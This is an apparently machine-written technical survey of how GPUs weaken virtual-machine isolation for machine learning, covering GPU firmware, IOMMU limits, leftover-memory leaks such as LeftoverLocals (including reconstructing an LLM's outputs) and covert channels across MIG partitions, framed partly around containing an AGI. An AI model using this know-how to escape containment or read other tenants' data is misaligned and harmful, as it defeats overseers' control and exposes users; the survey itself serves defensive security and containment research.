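# GPU firmware and shared memory as a weakness in virtual-machine isolation for machine learning

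## How virtual machines isolate code, and where the GPU fits in

A virtual machine is a complete operating system that runs inside another computer, on a share of that computer's processor, memory and disks. The physical machine and its own software are the *host*, and each virtual machine on it is a *guest*. A layer of software called the *hypervisor* starts the guests, divides the hardware among them and isolates them from one another. Cloud providers rely on it to put several customers, or *tenants*, who have no reason to trust one another on the same machine. Researchers rely on it to run programs they do not trust.

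Machine learning complicates this arrangement because it needs a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic cores and, in data centres, tens of gigabytes of its own memory. The GPU runs its own software, most of it closed to inspection, and reads and writes the host's main memory without going through the central processor (CPU). Engineers designed the hypervisor's controls around the CPU, and those controls do not automatically extend to the GPU. The degree of isolation that remains depends largely on how the operator attaches the GPU.

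### How a hypervisor confines a guest

The Intel and AMD processors in most servers rank running code by privilege, in levels known as *protection rings*. Ordinary programs run in ring 3, and the core of the operating system, the kernel, runs in ring 0. The processor blocks code outside ring 0 from using certain instructions, such as those that switch to a different set of memory tables. A guest has its own kernel, which is designed to run in ring 0, but a kernel with unrestricted access to ring 0 controls the whole machine. In 2005, Intel and AMD introduced the processor extensions VT-x and AMD-V to solve this problem. *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security* (Di Pietro and Lombardi, 2018) explains that these extensions add a more privileged level for the hypervisor, informally called ring −1. The guest's kernel can then run in ring 0 while the hypervisor keeps control of the machine.

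That higher privilege level lets the hypervisor *trap* certain operations. When the guest's kernel attempts one, the processor stops the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor, which carries out the operation, emulates its effect or refuses it. For example, when a guest tries to program a disk controller, a few thousand lines of hypervisor code may be emulating that controller. Most instructions don't trap, so they run at full speed.

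Memory needs a separate mechanism, because trapping every read and write would be far too slow. Any modern kernel keeps page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to locations in physical memory. For a guest, the processor adds a second lookup. It takes the result from the guest's own tables and translates it to a real physical location through another set of tables, which only the hypervisor can write. Intel calls this Extended Page Tables, and AMD calls it Rapid Virtualization Indexing. Inside a 64-gigabyte guest, memory appears to run from zero to 64 gigabytes, though the pages behind those addresses may be scattered across a much larger host. The guest's kernel can write anything into its own tables, but an access to an address with no entry in the second set reaches no memory and traps to the hypervisor.

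Di Pietro and Lombardi note that no virtualization product is free of bugs and that the attack surface grows with the amount of hardware the hypervisor has to emulate in software. They also point to Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that researchers used to read memory across boundaries that hardware virtualization was supposed to guarantee. Still, the same processor runs and checks the guest's code, and the hypervisor has the highest privilege level on it.

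### What a GPU adds

A GPU runs its own instructions, not the CPU's, so the CPU cannot trap them. Control over the GPU begins with the *GPU driver*, which has two parts. The user-mode part is a set of libraries inside each program that turns calls to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, into commands for the chip. The kernel-mode part runs with the privileges of the operating system and is what people usually mean by "GPU driver". *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as allocating GPU memory, switching between programs, managing the submission of commands and keeping each process's GPU data away from other processes. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) notes that once a program has copied data to the GPU, this driver manages the data instead of the operating system proper, and that drivers may not have had the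 same security scrutiny as operating systems.

Commands reach the GPU through queues in memory. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) traces this path on NVIDIA hardware. The driver writes a batch of commands into a region of memory called the pushbuffer. It adds an entry with the batch's address and length to a circular queue, moves the queue's end marker forward, and writes the queue's identifier to a "doorbell" register on the GPU. A unit inside the GPU then fetches the new entry and uses it to find and read the batch. The doorbell is written through an ordinary memory address, so if the hypervisor has mapped that register into a guest, the guest can submit work without trapping to the hypervisor. A hypervisor could withhold the mapping and inspect each submission, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that GPUs are used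 for.

This fetching is a form of *direct memory access* (DMA), in which a device such as a GPU, disk or network card reads or writes main memory without the CPU's help. VFIO is the part of Linux that hands devices to guests. The *VFIO* chapter of the Linux kernel documentation describes DMA as by far the most critical issue for security, since read and write access to system memory poses "the greatest risk to the overall system integrity". The second set of page tables doesn't restrict DMA, because the CPU applies those tables only to its own accesses. A device with unrestricted DMA could therefore read the hypervisor's memory or overwrite it.

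The *IOMMU*, a unit between the devices and main memory, translates and checks DMA requests, much as the second lookup does for the CPU's memory accesses. Intel calls its version VT-d, and AMD calls its version AMD-Vi. The hypervisor gives each device a table of the memory it may reach, and the IOMMU translates the device's requests through that table and blocks any that fall outside it. This protection has gaps that depend on how the machine is wired. Two functions on one expansion card may be able to reach each other without going through the IOMMU. Some bridges on PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects such cards, can also redirect a request from one device straight to another before it reaches the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into groups that it can isolate from everything else, and it gives each group a single owner. Linux also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, enabled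 by a setting with "unsafe" in its name.

Another limitation of the IOMMU, which no wiring can fix, is that it checks where a request goes but not what the data there means. If the driver has deliberately given the GPU write access to a page of host memory, the GPU can write anything into it.

Inside the GPU, a second system of address translation separates programs from one another. In NVIDIA's chips, as Lin and colleagues describe them, each process that uses the GPU has its own address space and its own *GPU page tables*, which have four or five levels and work much like a CPU's. The driver sets up the tables, and the GPU's memory management unit consults them whenever a GPU program accesses memory. Each entry holds the location of a page of 4 kilobytes, 64 kilobytes or 2 megabytes, a flag that makes the page read-only, a flag that marks privilege, and a field that records whether the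 page is in the GPU's own memory or the host's. This last field matters for isolation because it lets a single set of tables govern a GPU program's access to both memories. With NVIDIA's "unified virtual memory", the program uses a single range of addresses for both, and the driver moves pages between them.

The last component is the *GPU firmware*, the software on small processors inside the GPU that start, configure and manage it. In recent NVIDIA chips, most of the management firmware runs on the *GPU System Processor* (GSP). According to the *GSP Firmware* chapter of NVIDIA's driver manual, the GSP takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU, and the driver uses it by default on every GPU that has one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) calls the GSP the GPU's control plane and observes that it communicates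 only with the kernel-mode driver. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel-mode driver but not of the firmware. Gu and colleagues had to work out what the chip's internal processors do by watching the messages between them and the drivers and comparing these with NVIDIA's patents.

### Ways of attaching a GPU to untrusted code

The simplest method is *passthrough*, in which the hypervisor gives one guest direct use of a whole physical GPU and the guest runs the ordinary driver. NVIDIA's product for sharing one GPU among several guests is *vGPU*. Each guest has its own driver and what looks like its own GPU, while host software called the *vGPU manager* creates and manages these virtual GPUs. According to NVIDIA, each vGPU gets a fixed block of the card's memory at creation and keeps exclusive use of it until the manager destroys the vGPU. Work that has to be fast goes directly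 from the guest to the GPU, and only less urgent management operations pass through the manager.

In the basic form of vGPU, tenants take turns on the GPU's compute units. *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) instead divides the chip itself into as many as seven partitions, each with its own compute units and memory. According to NVIDIA, each partition has a separate path through the memory system, with its own crossbar ports, second-level cache banks, memory controllers and memory address buses. NVIDIA does not list the PCIe link to the host or the GSP among these separate components.

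Many operators run each customer's program in a *container* instead of a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system they run on. Containers start in seconds and waste little memory, but they all share the host's kernel. Di Pietro and Lombardi judge their isolation much weaker than that of virtual machines because it depends on the separation of processes inside one operating system. Containers that use a GPU also share the host's GPU driver.

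| Way of attaching | Where the kernel-mode GPU driver runs | What tenants share | Who enforces the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | In the one guest that holds the GPU | Nothing at the same moment; the same card, with its memory and firmware, one after another | Hypervisor and IOMMU for host memory; whoever resets and clears the card between tenants |
| vGPU, taking turns | In each guest, with the vGPU manager on the host | Compute units, caches, engines, firmware and PCIe link; GPU memory is divided | vGPU manager, firmware and the GPU's memory management unit; IOMMU for host memory |
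| vGPU on MIG partitions | In each guest, with the vGPU manager on the host | Firmware and PCIe link | MIG hardware for compute units, caches and GPU memory; otherwise as in the row above |
| Containers on one GPU | Once, in the host's kernel | Host kernel, GPU driver, firmware and the whole GPU | Host kernel and GPU driver, with the GPU page tables; no hypervisor, unless the containers run inside a guest |
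| Containers with a MIG partition each | Once, in the host's kernel | Host kernel, GPU driver, firmware and PCIe link | MIG hardware inside the GPU; host kernel and GPU driver for everything else |

NVIDIA credits both forms of vGPU with "strong hardware-based memory and fault isolation", yet it recommends the turn-taking form for deployments whose isolation requirements are not strict, or where MIG is unavailable, which is fairly common. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), a framework for comparing sharing methods, treats MIG as the practical upper limit of isolation in NVIDIA's current products. It also notes that only certain data-centre and high-end workstation cards offer MIG, that the partitions come in fixed sizes, and that an operator has to halt the running work to change them. With the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, NVIDIA also introduced a hybrid in which several guests take turns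 on one MIG partition. MIG then isolates guests in different partitions from each other, but not guests that share a partition.

*Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of giving virtual machines access to a GPU. It rated full emulation the safest in principle, because the hypervisor imitates the GPU in software, intercepts every call and can refuse any of them, but emulation was far too slow for serious computing. Forwarding came next. In this method, a stub in the guest passes CUDA calls to a real driver in a privileged part of the host. The guest sees a narrower interface than the raw hardware, but all tenants depend on one large driver that was not designed to isolate them from each other, and an attacker who compromises it may gain control of the entire system. Passthrough gave the hypervisor the least opportunity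 to intervene.

Forwarding is still used, but *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024) notes that someone must revise the wrapper libraries whenever the GPU frameworks change. With Intel's GVT-g, the guest uses a standard driver and accesses the performance-critical parts of the GPU directly, while the hypervisor mediates access to the rest.

In 2014, Maurice and colleagues knew of no cloud provider that had deployed the remaining option, SR-IOV, in which one card appears on the PCIe bus as several devices and the hypervisor gives each guest a different one. They guessed that such hardware would stop tenants from reading each other's memory directly, but that indirect leaks would remain because closing them conflicts with sharing resources for speed. SR-IOV has since become the foundation of NVIDIA's product. In *vfio/nvidia-vgpu* (Wang, 2025), a document that NVIDIA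 proposed for the Linux kernel, each vGPU runs on one of these virtual devices, and the host's drivers manage it by sending requests to the GSP firmware.

### One copy of model weights, component by component

Suppose a guest has 64 gigabytes of memory and one NVIDIA H100 in passthrough. Gu and colleagues tested a guest of that size with the same kind of GPU, but in this example the confidential-computing features they were studying are off. A program in the guest wants to load a language model of 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it must move 14 gigabytes to the GPU. The transfer has to cross the stack that Volos and colleagues drew in their 2018 slides for *Graviton*, a proposal for protected execution on GPUs: application, runtime library, driver, hypervisor, bus, and the GPU's command processor and DMA engines.

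1. The program reads the weights from disk into its own memory and calls CUDA's copy function. The CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver, both closed source, take the call. They work inside the program's memory and could read or alter the weights at this point.

2. The guest's kernel and its GPU driver have done their main work earlier. The driver has created a command queue, reserved 14 gigabytes of GPU memory and seen to the GPU page tables, relying on the GSP firmware for part of the management. It must also hold the source pages still, or pass the data in pieces through a buffer that stays put, because a DMA transfer goes wrong if the kernel moves a page halfway through. A mistaken table entry here could send the weights into another process's memory.

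3. The driver writes the copy command into the pushbuffer, adds the queue entry and rings the doorbell. The hypervisor takes no part. Its contribution was to map the doorbell register into this guest and into no other.

4. The GPU fetches the command by DMA and passes it to a copy engine. The CPU is now out of the picture, and everything depends on the GPU's circuits and on the firmware that configured them.

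5. The GPU's memory management unit looks up both addresses. The entry for the source points to host memory and the entry for the destination points to the GPU's own.

6. A read request goes out over PCIe. Any bridge or switch on the way has to send it up to the IOMMU and not across to a neighbouring device. The IOMMU replaces the guest's idea of the address with the real one, using the table the hypervisor wrote, and blocks the request if it finds no entry.

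7. The data returns over PCIe, unencrypted, and the copy engine writes it into GPU memory. It stays readable there. As Gu and colleagues point out, a GPU can only work on code and data that sit in its memory as plaintext.

The host and the tenant depend on different parts of this chain. To keep the weights secret, the tenant must trust all of it, from the CUDA libraries to the copy engine. The host needs to trust much less. It should assume that a hostile guest controls its own driver completely and can write GPU page-table entries for any address in the machine. Only step 6 then protects the host's memory. The host therefore relies heavily on the IOMMU, its tables and the layout of the bus, but the operator chose these components and can examine them. The IOMMU does little to protect the guest itself, because the hypervisor usually opens all of the guest's memory to the guest's GPU. A subverted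 GPU could therefore read the guest's kernel as easily as the weights.

With vGPU, the request for memory in step 2 involves the vGPU manager, a host component that has to parse messages from a guest that may be hostile. Containers make a larger change, because the kernel-mode driver in steps 2 and 3 is then the host's own. It runs in ring 0 of the physical machine and takes calls from every tenant, so a driver flaw that passthrough would have confined to one guest becomes a flaw in the host's kernel.

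### The claim that GPUs lack the CPU's protections

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy introduced this weakness to the AI safety literature in a single sentence of *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They asked how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most tasks, without knowing what it would try to do. They reviewed existing tools for confining software and found virtual machines a significant improvement over nothing, with two reservations. People were still finding ways to break out of leading products, and GPUs have highly complex firmware and share memory with the host but "lack the protection mechanisms that CPUs have".

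The only source cited for the 2016 sentence is the 2014 paper by Maurice and colleagues. It is a careful study of a narrower question, whether one tenant can recover data that an earlier tenant left in GPU memory, and it found that this was possible in several set-ups. It has no experiments on firmware or on a GPU attacking host memory. It also partly contradicts the broad reading of the 2016 sentence, since it credits the IOMMU with preventing DMA attacks, and its experiments ran virtual machines with Intel's version switched on. Maurice and colleagues did warn that the IOMMU is itself open to attack, and that GPU designers had aimed for performance and had not planned for several users on one chip. The citation therefore supports a general worry about GPUs in virtual machines but does not establish the specific claim, which has to be judged on the hardware itself.

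The claim about firmware was right and has become more so. The GSP first appeared in NVIDIA's Turing generation, two years after Babcock and colleagues wrote. *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, from the Linux news site Phoronix, reports that NVIDIA contributed 62 megabytes of GSP firmware to the collection that Linux distributions ship. The total covers several families of chips, and any one card loads only part of it, but it is still a large body of privileged code that outsiders have only in binary form.

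NVIDIA controls which firmware may run on the GSP. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor on Hopper and Blackwell chips starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the card has power. It checks the signature on a first piece of firmware, which then checks and starts the GSP's firmware. A valid signature proves that the code came from NVIDIA, but not that it is free of bugs.

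A data-centre GPU has its own memory and, if an IOMMU is in place, can reach only the parts of the host's memory that the hypervisor has opened to it, so it "shares memory with the host" only in a loose sense. But Mittal and colleagues observed in 2018 that GPU and CPU memory used to be separate, which made it hard for an error on one side to corrupt the other, and that recent designs share virtual and sometimes even physical memory. Unified virtual memory is one example.

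The last part is not literally true of current hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs have a memory management unit, separate page tables for each process, read-only pages and a privilege flag. The page tables are stored in the same physical memory as the tenants' data, and Lin and colleagues exploited this in GPUBreach, where they flipped bits in the tables and then took over the host. But CPUs also keep their page tables in ordinary memory, and attackers had corrupted those in the same way years earlier.

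GPUs lack the ring model. On a CPU, a single ranking covers hypervisor, kernel and program, and the processor checks it whenever code attempts something privileged. A GPU's compute cores run customers' programs at the lowest level of privilege, while the driver on the host, the firmware and the memory management unit, which applies the page tables, hold authority over the chip. Since no ring number marks out privileged code, Lin and colleagues count a party as privileged on the GPU if it can do what the kernel-mode driver can, such as reading any GPU memory or issuing control commands. Mittal and colleagues had already complained that the division of labour between GPU hardware and software was unclear and kept changing from one generation to the next, which makes it difficult to reason about what the whole system guarantees.

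The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page, which covers the small controllers in NVIDIA's chips up to the Ampere generation, lists three privilege modes for firmware, called heavy secure, light secure and non-secure. Code in heavy secure mode, the highest, can reach nearly everything on the chip and can do things that the host's CPU cannot, such as setting up a write-protected region of GPU memory. These modes rank NVIDIA's own code and do not isolate one customer's program from another's. The machine's operator chooses the hypervisor, which has the highest privilege on the CPU, but only the vendor can sign code for the highest mode on the GPU. The controllers also have DMA engines that can reach the host's memory as well as the card's.

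A year after the original claim, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) dropped the remark about missing protections. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, they pointed instead to the GPU driver, which has a complicated attack surface and an "unavoidable need for low-level hardware access", and suggested restricting the calls that a contained program may make to it. This description is still accurate for current hardware, but it leaves out the firmware, which has since taken over much of the driver's work.

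## Data left behind in GPU memory

When a CPU program requests memory, the operating system fills each new page with zeros so the program cannot read data left by a previous program. For a long time, GPU drivers did not do this. Freeing a block of GPU memory only marked it as available, and the old contents stayed until a later program overwrote them. The 2016 claim about GPUs and virtual machines is based on a 2014 study by Maurice and colleagues. They cite earlier work by Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, who recovered plaintext and encryption keys from GPU memory on machines without virtualization.

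Clearing GPU memory reduces performance because overwriting a buffer takes time in proportion to its size and uses memory bandwidth, which is usually the scarcest resource in GPU computing.

The hypervisor's page tables and the IOMMU control access only to main memory. When a guest with a passthrough GPU shuts down, the hypervisor takes back the guest's main memory and can assign the card to another guest, but neither mechanism clears the card's own memory.

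### Recovering an earlier guest's data

Maurice and colleagues studied an attacker who gets the GPU after the victim has finished with it. They wrote one small program that filled the GPU's main memory (*global memory*) with recognizable strings and then freed it, and another that allocated memory through the normal CUDA interface and searched it for those strings. Between the two runs they did one of five things, ranging from switching user accounts to hard-rebooting the machine.

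They ran this on bare machines, in guests under two common hypervisors (Xen and KVM), and on a rented Amazon instance that used Xen. All the guests had an NVIDIA GPU in passthrough. The outcome depended mostly on *ECC*, the error-correcting code that uses extra memory bits to detect and repair flipped ones. These are the results for guests in the laboratory:

| Step between writing and searching | ECC on | ECC off |
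|---|---|---|
| Switch to another user in the same guest | Leak | Leak |
| Reboot the guest | No leak | Leak |
| Reset the GPU | No leak | Leak |
| Destroy the guest and start a new one | No leak | Leak |
| Hard reboot of the physical machine | No leak | No leak |

The fourth row matters most for virtualization. With ECC off, a new guest read strings that a destroyed guest had written, under both Xen and KVM. The attacker needed only ordinary calls to allocate memory and copy it back, without compromising the hypervisor or having special privileges inside the new guest.

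A further test on a bare machine varied ECC together with *persistence mode*, a setting that keeps the driver loaded while no program is using the GPU. Switching users was safe only with ECC on and persistence mode off. In that combination, the driver reloads each time a GPU program starts, and the reload seems to trigger the clearing. Reloading with ECC off clears nothing. Maurice and colleagues concluded that the clearing exists to make ECC work and has no security purpose. ECC probably needs it because it computes its extra bits from the stored data, so the driver has to write known values everywhere before the first read.

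This makes the "ECC on" column less reassuring. In passthrough, the guest supplies the driver. If loading the driver is what clears the card, then erasing the previous tenant's data depends on the next tenant's driver, and the next tenant may be the attacker. The experiments showed that ECC protected against a tenant with a standard driver. They did not test a driver altered to skip the clearing, so they do not establish whether ECC would stop a tenant who controls the whole guest.

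On Amazon's instance, ECC was on and persistence off by default. A customer could turn ECC off to free the 12.5% of the card's memory that it used. Maurice and colleagues turned it off and saw leaks within their own guest. They also outlined an attack on other customers, in which the attacker publishes a ready-made guest image with ECC disabled, waits for victims to use it, then tries to rent the same physical machines after them. They did not carry it out because they would have had to rent many instances with no guarantee of getting a victim's hardware. Amazon's security team told them that it already dealt with such concerns before giving an instance to a new user, but did not explain how it cleaned the memory. The study therefore shows that data can pass from one guest to the next in a laboratory, but does not show this happening between customers of a real cloud.

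A second method bypassed the GPU's memory management unit and read the memory through registers that the card exposes on the PCI bus. On a machine without virtualization, an administrator could copy the card's entire memory this way. Inside a guest virtual machine, the method returned only filler values because the hypervisor emulates those registers.

Maurice and colleagues used the same method to show that overwriting GPU memory doesn't always erase a program's data. They ran a CUDA program, then a second one that allocated as much GPU memory as it could and overwrote it. A full copy of the memory still contained some of the first program's data, because fragmentation had kept the second program from allocating every block. On cards with ECC, they recommended turning it on and then resetting the GPU or reloading the driver to clear the memory.

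### LeftoverLocals

Ten years later, in January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published a flaw that exposed leftover data in a different memory. This time the attacker's program ran alongside the victim's. *LeftoverLocals* explains that a GPU consists of many compute units, each with a small, fast store called *local memory*, where a program keeps values it is about to reuse. NVIDIA calls it shared memory. Each store typically holds between 16 and 64 kilobytes. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes each, about 5.5 megabytes in all.

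GPUs run work as short programs, and a language model launches at least one for each of its layers. The GPU usually finishes each program before starting the next, which may belong to another user. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory between programs, so an attacker could repeatedly launch a program of fewer than ten lines to copy whatever data remained there. The attacker needed only ordinary permission to use the GPU, and the victim had almost no way to notice, because GPUs do not check or log when a program reads memory it has never written to.

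Trail of Bits used this to eavesdrop on a chat with a language model of 7 billion parameters, running on the Radeon card in the open-source program llama.cpp. Each launch of the attacker's program yielded up to 5.5 megabytes, which over the model's 33 layers came to about 181 megabytes per query. The attack then had two stages:

1. Roughly 80 megabytes of the haul were fragments of the model's weights. They were far too little to rebuild the model but enough, in the researchers' judgement, to recognize which public model it was. The attacker could then download the complete weights.

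2. The last layer multiplies a weight matrix of about 128 megabytes by an input vector of about 4 kilobytes. The attacker now had the matrix, and the vector was small enough to sit whole in local memory. With both in hand, the attacker could repeat the last multiplication and obtain the model's next word.

The reconstructed answer was close to the original. Some words were repeated or missing because the attacker's program ran at the wrong moment, and a few were replaced by similar ones, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name. Trail of Bits describe the match as high fidelity but give no error rate.

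The demonstration may have been easier than a real attack for two reasons. First, the researchers replaced llama.cpp's routine for the last multiplication with their own, because the original did not keep the whole input vector in local memory. They considered their version closer to normal GPU practice and said a more complicated method would work on the original. Second, the second stage depends on a model with public weights. An attacker targeting a model with private weights would still collect fragments of weights and intermediate values, but would have no full matrix to multiply by.

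The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The public advisory from CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, lists the same three vendors as failing to isolate the memory of separate processes. Google later observed the leak on some Imagination GPUs, although the one that Trail of Bits tested had returned only zeros. NVIDIA and Intel devices also returned zeros, and NVIDIA confirmed that its products were not affected. Trail of Bits suggests that earlier research into leaks on NVIDIA GPUs may have prompted the company to fix the problem. Arm's GPUs returned some nonzero data, which Arm attributed to something other than a leak.

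The attacker had to be running on the same machine at the same time as the victim. Trail of Bits showed the leak between users of a Linux server, between programs on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers, but not between virtual machines. They thought the large cloud providers were unlikely to share a GPU among customers, and expected products such as vGPU and AMD's equivalent, MxGPU, to prevent the leak by dividing the GPU physically, but said they had no conclusive evidence.

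That expectation fits MIG better than the turn-taking form of vGPU. The difference did not matter for this flaw on NVIDIA hardware, where the GPU cleared local memory anyway, but it did on AMD hardware. AMD's bulletin on LeftoverLocals, *GPU Memory Leaks*, lists separate "Inter-VM" fixes for two data-centre GPUs, the MI210 and the MI300X. AMD evidently considered guests on those GPUs exposed to each other, though the bulletin reports no attack between them.

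### Fixes from 2024 to 2026

A proper fix has to clear local memory as part of the same step that ends a program. In January 2024, one open-source driver for AMD GPUs did clear local memory, but it used a separate program launched afterwards. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker's program could be queued between the original program and the clearing program.

By the time of publication, Apple had fixed its M3 and A17 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked data. Qualcomm had a firmware patch for some devices, and Imagination had released a fixed driver kit the month before.

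AMD took longer to fix the problem. It created an operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it. AMD warns that it slows down machines on which several processes would otherwise share the GPU. The fix for leaks between guests reached the MI300X in May 2024 and the MI210 in June 2025, where it required new firmware and a new host driver. For several other data-centre cards, AMD only tells customers in its bulletin to contact the company.

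Meanwhile, researchers found the same fault in other parts of the GPU. Pustelnik, Saß and Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin read leftover pixel data from registers, the tiny stores that hold the values a core is working on. AMD responded in *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* with the same optional mode, and was still adding fixes for laptop and embedded chips in February 2026. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, first published in February 2025, concerns global memory, which Maurice and colleagues had examined. AMD's Linux drivers did not clear this memory sufficiently, so one process could read another's leftover data. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel contains the fix. AMD listed its Instinct data-centre GPUs as unaffected and did not believe that products using ROCm, its platform for GPU computing, were affected either.

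In May 2026, a related flaw became public in the compute part of AMD's Linux driver. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-46229 Detail* (2026), that code asked for memory to be wiped on release but did not ask for it to be clear on allocation. Remnants of old GPU page tables therefore ended up in new buffers, where they crashed software that passes data between GPUs. The entry describes no theft of another user's data. The driver already requested clear memory when allocating it for other programs, which shows how easily a protection can be missed when a driver has more than one way to allocate memory.

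Clearing GPU memory only at allocation or only at release leaves a gap. Maurice and colleagues noted that zeroing at allocation does not stop an attacker who reads the card's memory without allocating any, as their second method did. Wiping at release covers that case but misses memory that another part of the driver frees without wiping.

### What operators clear, and what a customer can check

Driver fixes isolate programs that use the same driver from one another. When guests use a passthrough GPU in turn, the operator has to clear the card between them, and common cloud software does not do it automatically. One example is Nova, the component of the open-source cloud system OpenStack that creates guests and assigns devices to them. *Support for “one time use” devices*, an OpenStack design document for the 2025.2 release, warns that a GPU "might have sensitive residue in memory" after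 use and states that Nova will not clean it. Normally a device becomes available again as soon as its guest is gone. With the document's new option, Nova holds the device back until the operator's own procedure has cleaned it and marked it as usable. For now, the option covers only whole physical devices, not the virtual devices on which NVIDIA's current vGPU runs.

Sharing a GPU also makes its memory harder to clear. According to an undated support page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, all its GPU instances use passthrough. But AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) describes instances with as little as one-eighth of a GPU and 3 gigabytes of memory, contrary to the 2024 expectation that large clouds would not divide GPUs. When one customer gives up a share of a GPU that others are still using, the operator cannot reset the whole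 card without interrupting them, so it must clear that share separately.

From inside a guest, a customer can check whether ECC and persistence mode are on, and can compare driver versions with the vendor's bulletins. Trail of Bits published programs that test for data left in local memory. For global memory, a customer can repeat the 2014 experiment by writing known strings, releasing the guest, starting another and searching for the strings. Finding them would prove a leak. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there is no leak, because the new guest may be on a different card and the search covers only the memory that the driver allocates. AMD's fixes between guests are in the host's driver and firmware, so the customer has to ask the operator whether they are installed.

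According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode securely erases sensitive data in GPU memory before the GPU is reused. However, copies can remain in the machine's main memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers ran a language model partly on a GPU and searched main memory after a request. They found nine marked pieces of the prompt, and after two more requests they could recover all sixteen they had planted.

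Proving that an entire machine holds no old data is possible in principle. *Memory Wipes*, an undated post by samdorey on work by the hardware design firm Amodo, describes a scheme for inspectors who want to verify what an AI cluster has been running. The inspector sends a random seed, from which the machine must compute values that fill all its memory. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and sets a very short deadline for each reply. A machine that secretly kept old data would have no room for some of the values and would have to recompute them. The scheme works if recomputing a value takes more steps than the machine can perform before the deadline. In the tests, the CPU performed 40.9 million steps a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed, so the design made each value in main memory take at least 65,536 steps to recompute.

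Extrapolating from tests on a server with NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates that proving memory has been overwritten would take 43 minutes for one compute tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system without its disks, and about a day with them. The 43 minutes are spent computing the values to write, which an operator who trusts its own machines could skip by overwriting the memory without a proof. With the disks, slow writes account for most of the day. A cloud customer cannot demand this proof from inside a guest because it requires a stripped-down operating system in control of the whole machine.

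## Side channels between tenants of a partitioned GPU

Clearing GPU memory, or giving each tenant a separate block of it, stops one tenant from reading what another has written, but a tenant can still tell when another is busy. Programs on the same GPU share some hardware and slow each other down when they compete for it. A program that times its own operations can therefore learn about its neighbour through this *side channel*, without reading the neighbour's data. Maurice and colleagues expected such indirect leaks to persist even as hardware improved.

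When tenants compete for shared hardware, which is called *contention*, one can learn about another's activity from delays and evictions. A delay occurs when two tenants send requests to the same unit at the same moment and one has to wait. An eviction occurs when a cache, a small, fast store, discards an old entry to make room for a new one. To detect evictions, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times reading the data back. A slow read means the victim's activity pushed an entry out. The attacker can check for evictions after the victim has stopped, but can observe a delay only while the victim is running.

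Many studies first demonstrate a *covert channel*, in which two cooperating programs use contention to pass messages across a boundary that should block them. The sender creates contention for a 1 and stays idle for a 0. An attacker using this method needs the sender to run inside the victim's environment, for example as a tampered software library that can read secret keys but has no network connection. A side-channel attack doesn't need a sender, but the attacker has to interpret the contention caused by the victim's normal activity.

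### From shared GPUs to MIG

In 2018, *Rendered Insecure* extended these attacks to graphics and general computing on NVIDIA GPUs. bit-tech (2018) reported that one attack identified the websites a victim visited from the GPU's memory use or its performance counters, which record how heavily each part of the chip is used. Ordinary programs could read more than 200 such counters, according to Dark Reading's *New Side-Channel Attacks Target Graphics Processing Units*. Nael Abu-Ghazaleh, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading that the greatest danger was in shared machine-learning clouds. Two years later, *Leaky DNN*, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, used the GPU's switching between programs to steal secrets of deep-learning models.

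These attackers shared a whole GPU with their victims. MIG, which divides the chip into hardware partitions, looked like a remedy. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) extended cache attacks to linked GPUs and listed MIG among the possible defences, though the older machines they studied lacked MIG.

A GPU caches recent address translations in *translation lookaside buffers* (TLBs) so that it doesn't have to search its page tables at every memory access. NVIDIA had described each MIG partition's path through memory as separate, but it had not listed the TLBs among the divided parts. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) worked out the TLBs' structure by altering page-table entries and checking whether the GPU still used the old translation. They found that all partitions shared the last and largest TLB.

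Programs rarely reach that TLB, because the smaller ones in front of it already cover a lot of memory. A sender can reach it deliberately by touching enough scattered addresses, so the flaw suited covert channels best. Zhang and colleagues sent up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy on partitions rented from Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider. The rate stayed above 25,000 while the victim was training a neural network. In a preliminary side-channel test, they also identified which of six machine-learning frameworks another partition was running. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no update before publishing. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA has since said that it mitigated the TLB channel in Hopper, the next generation.

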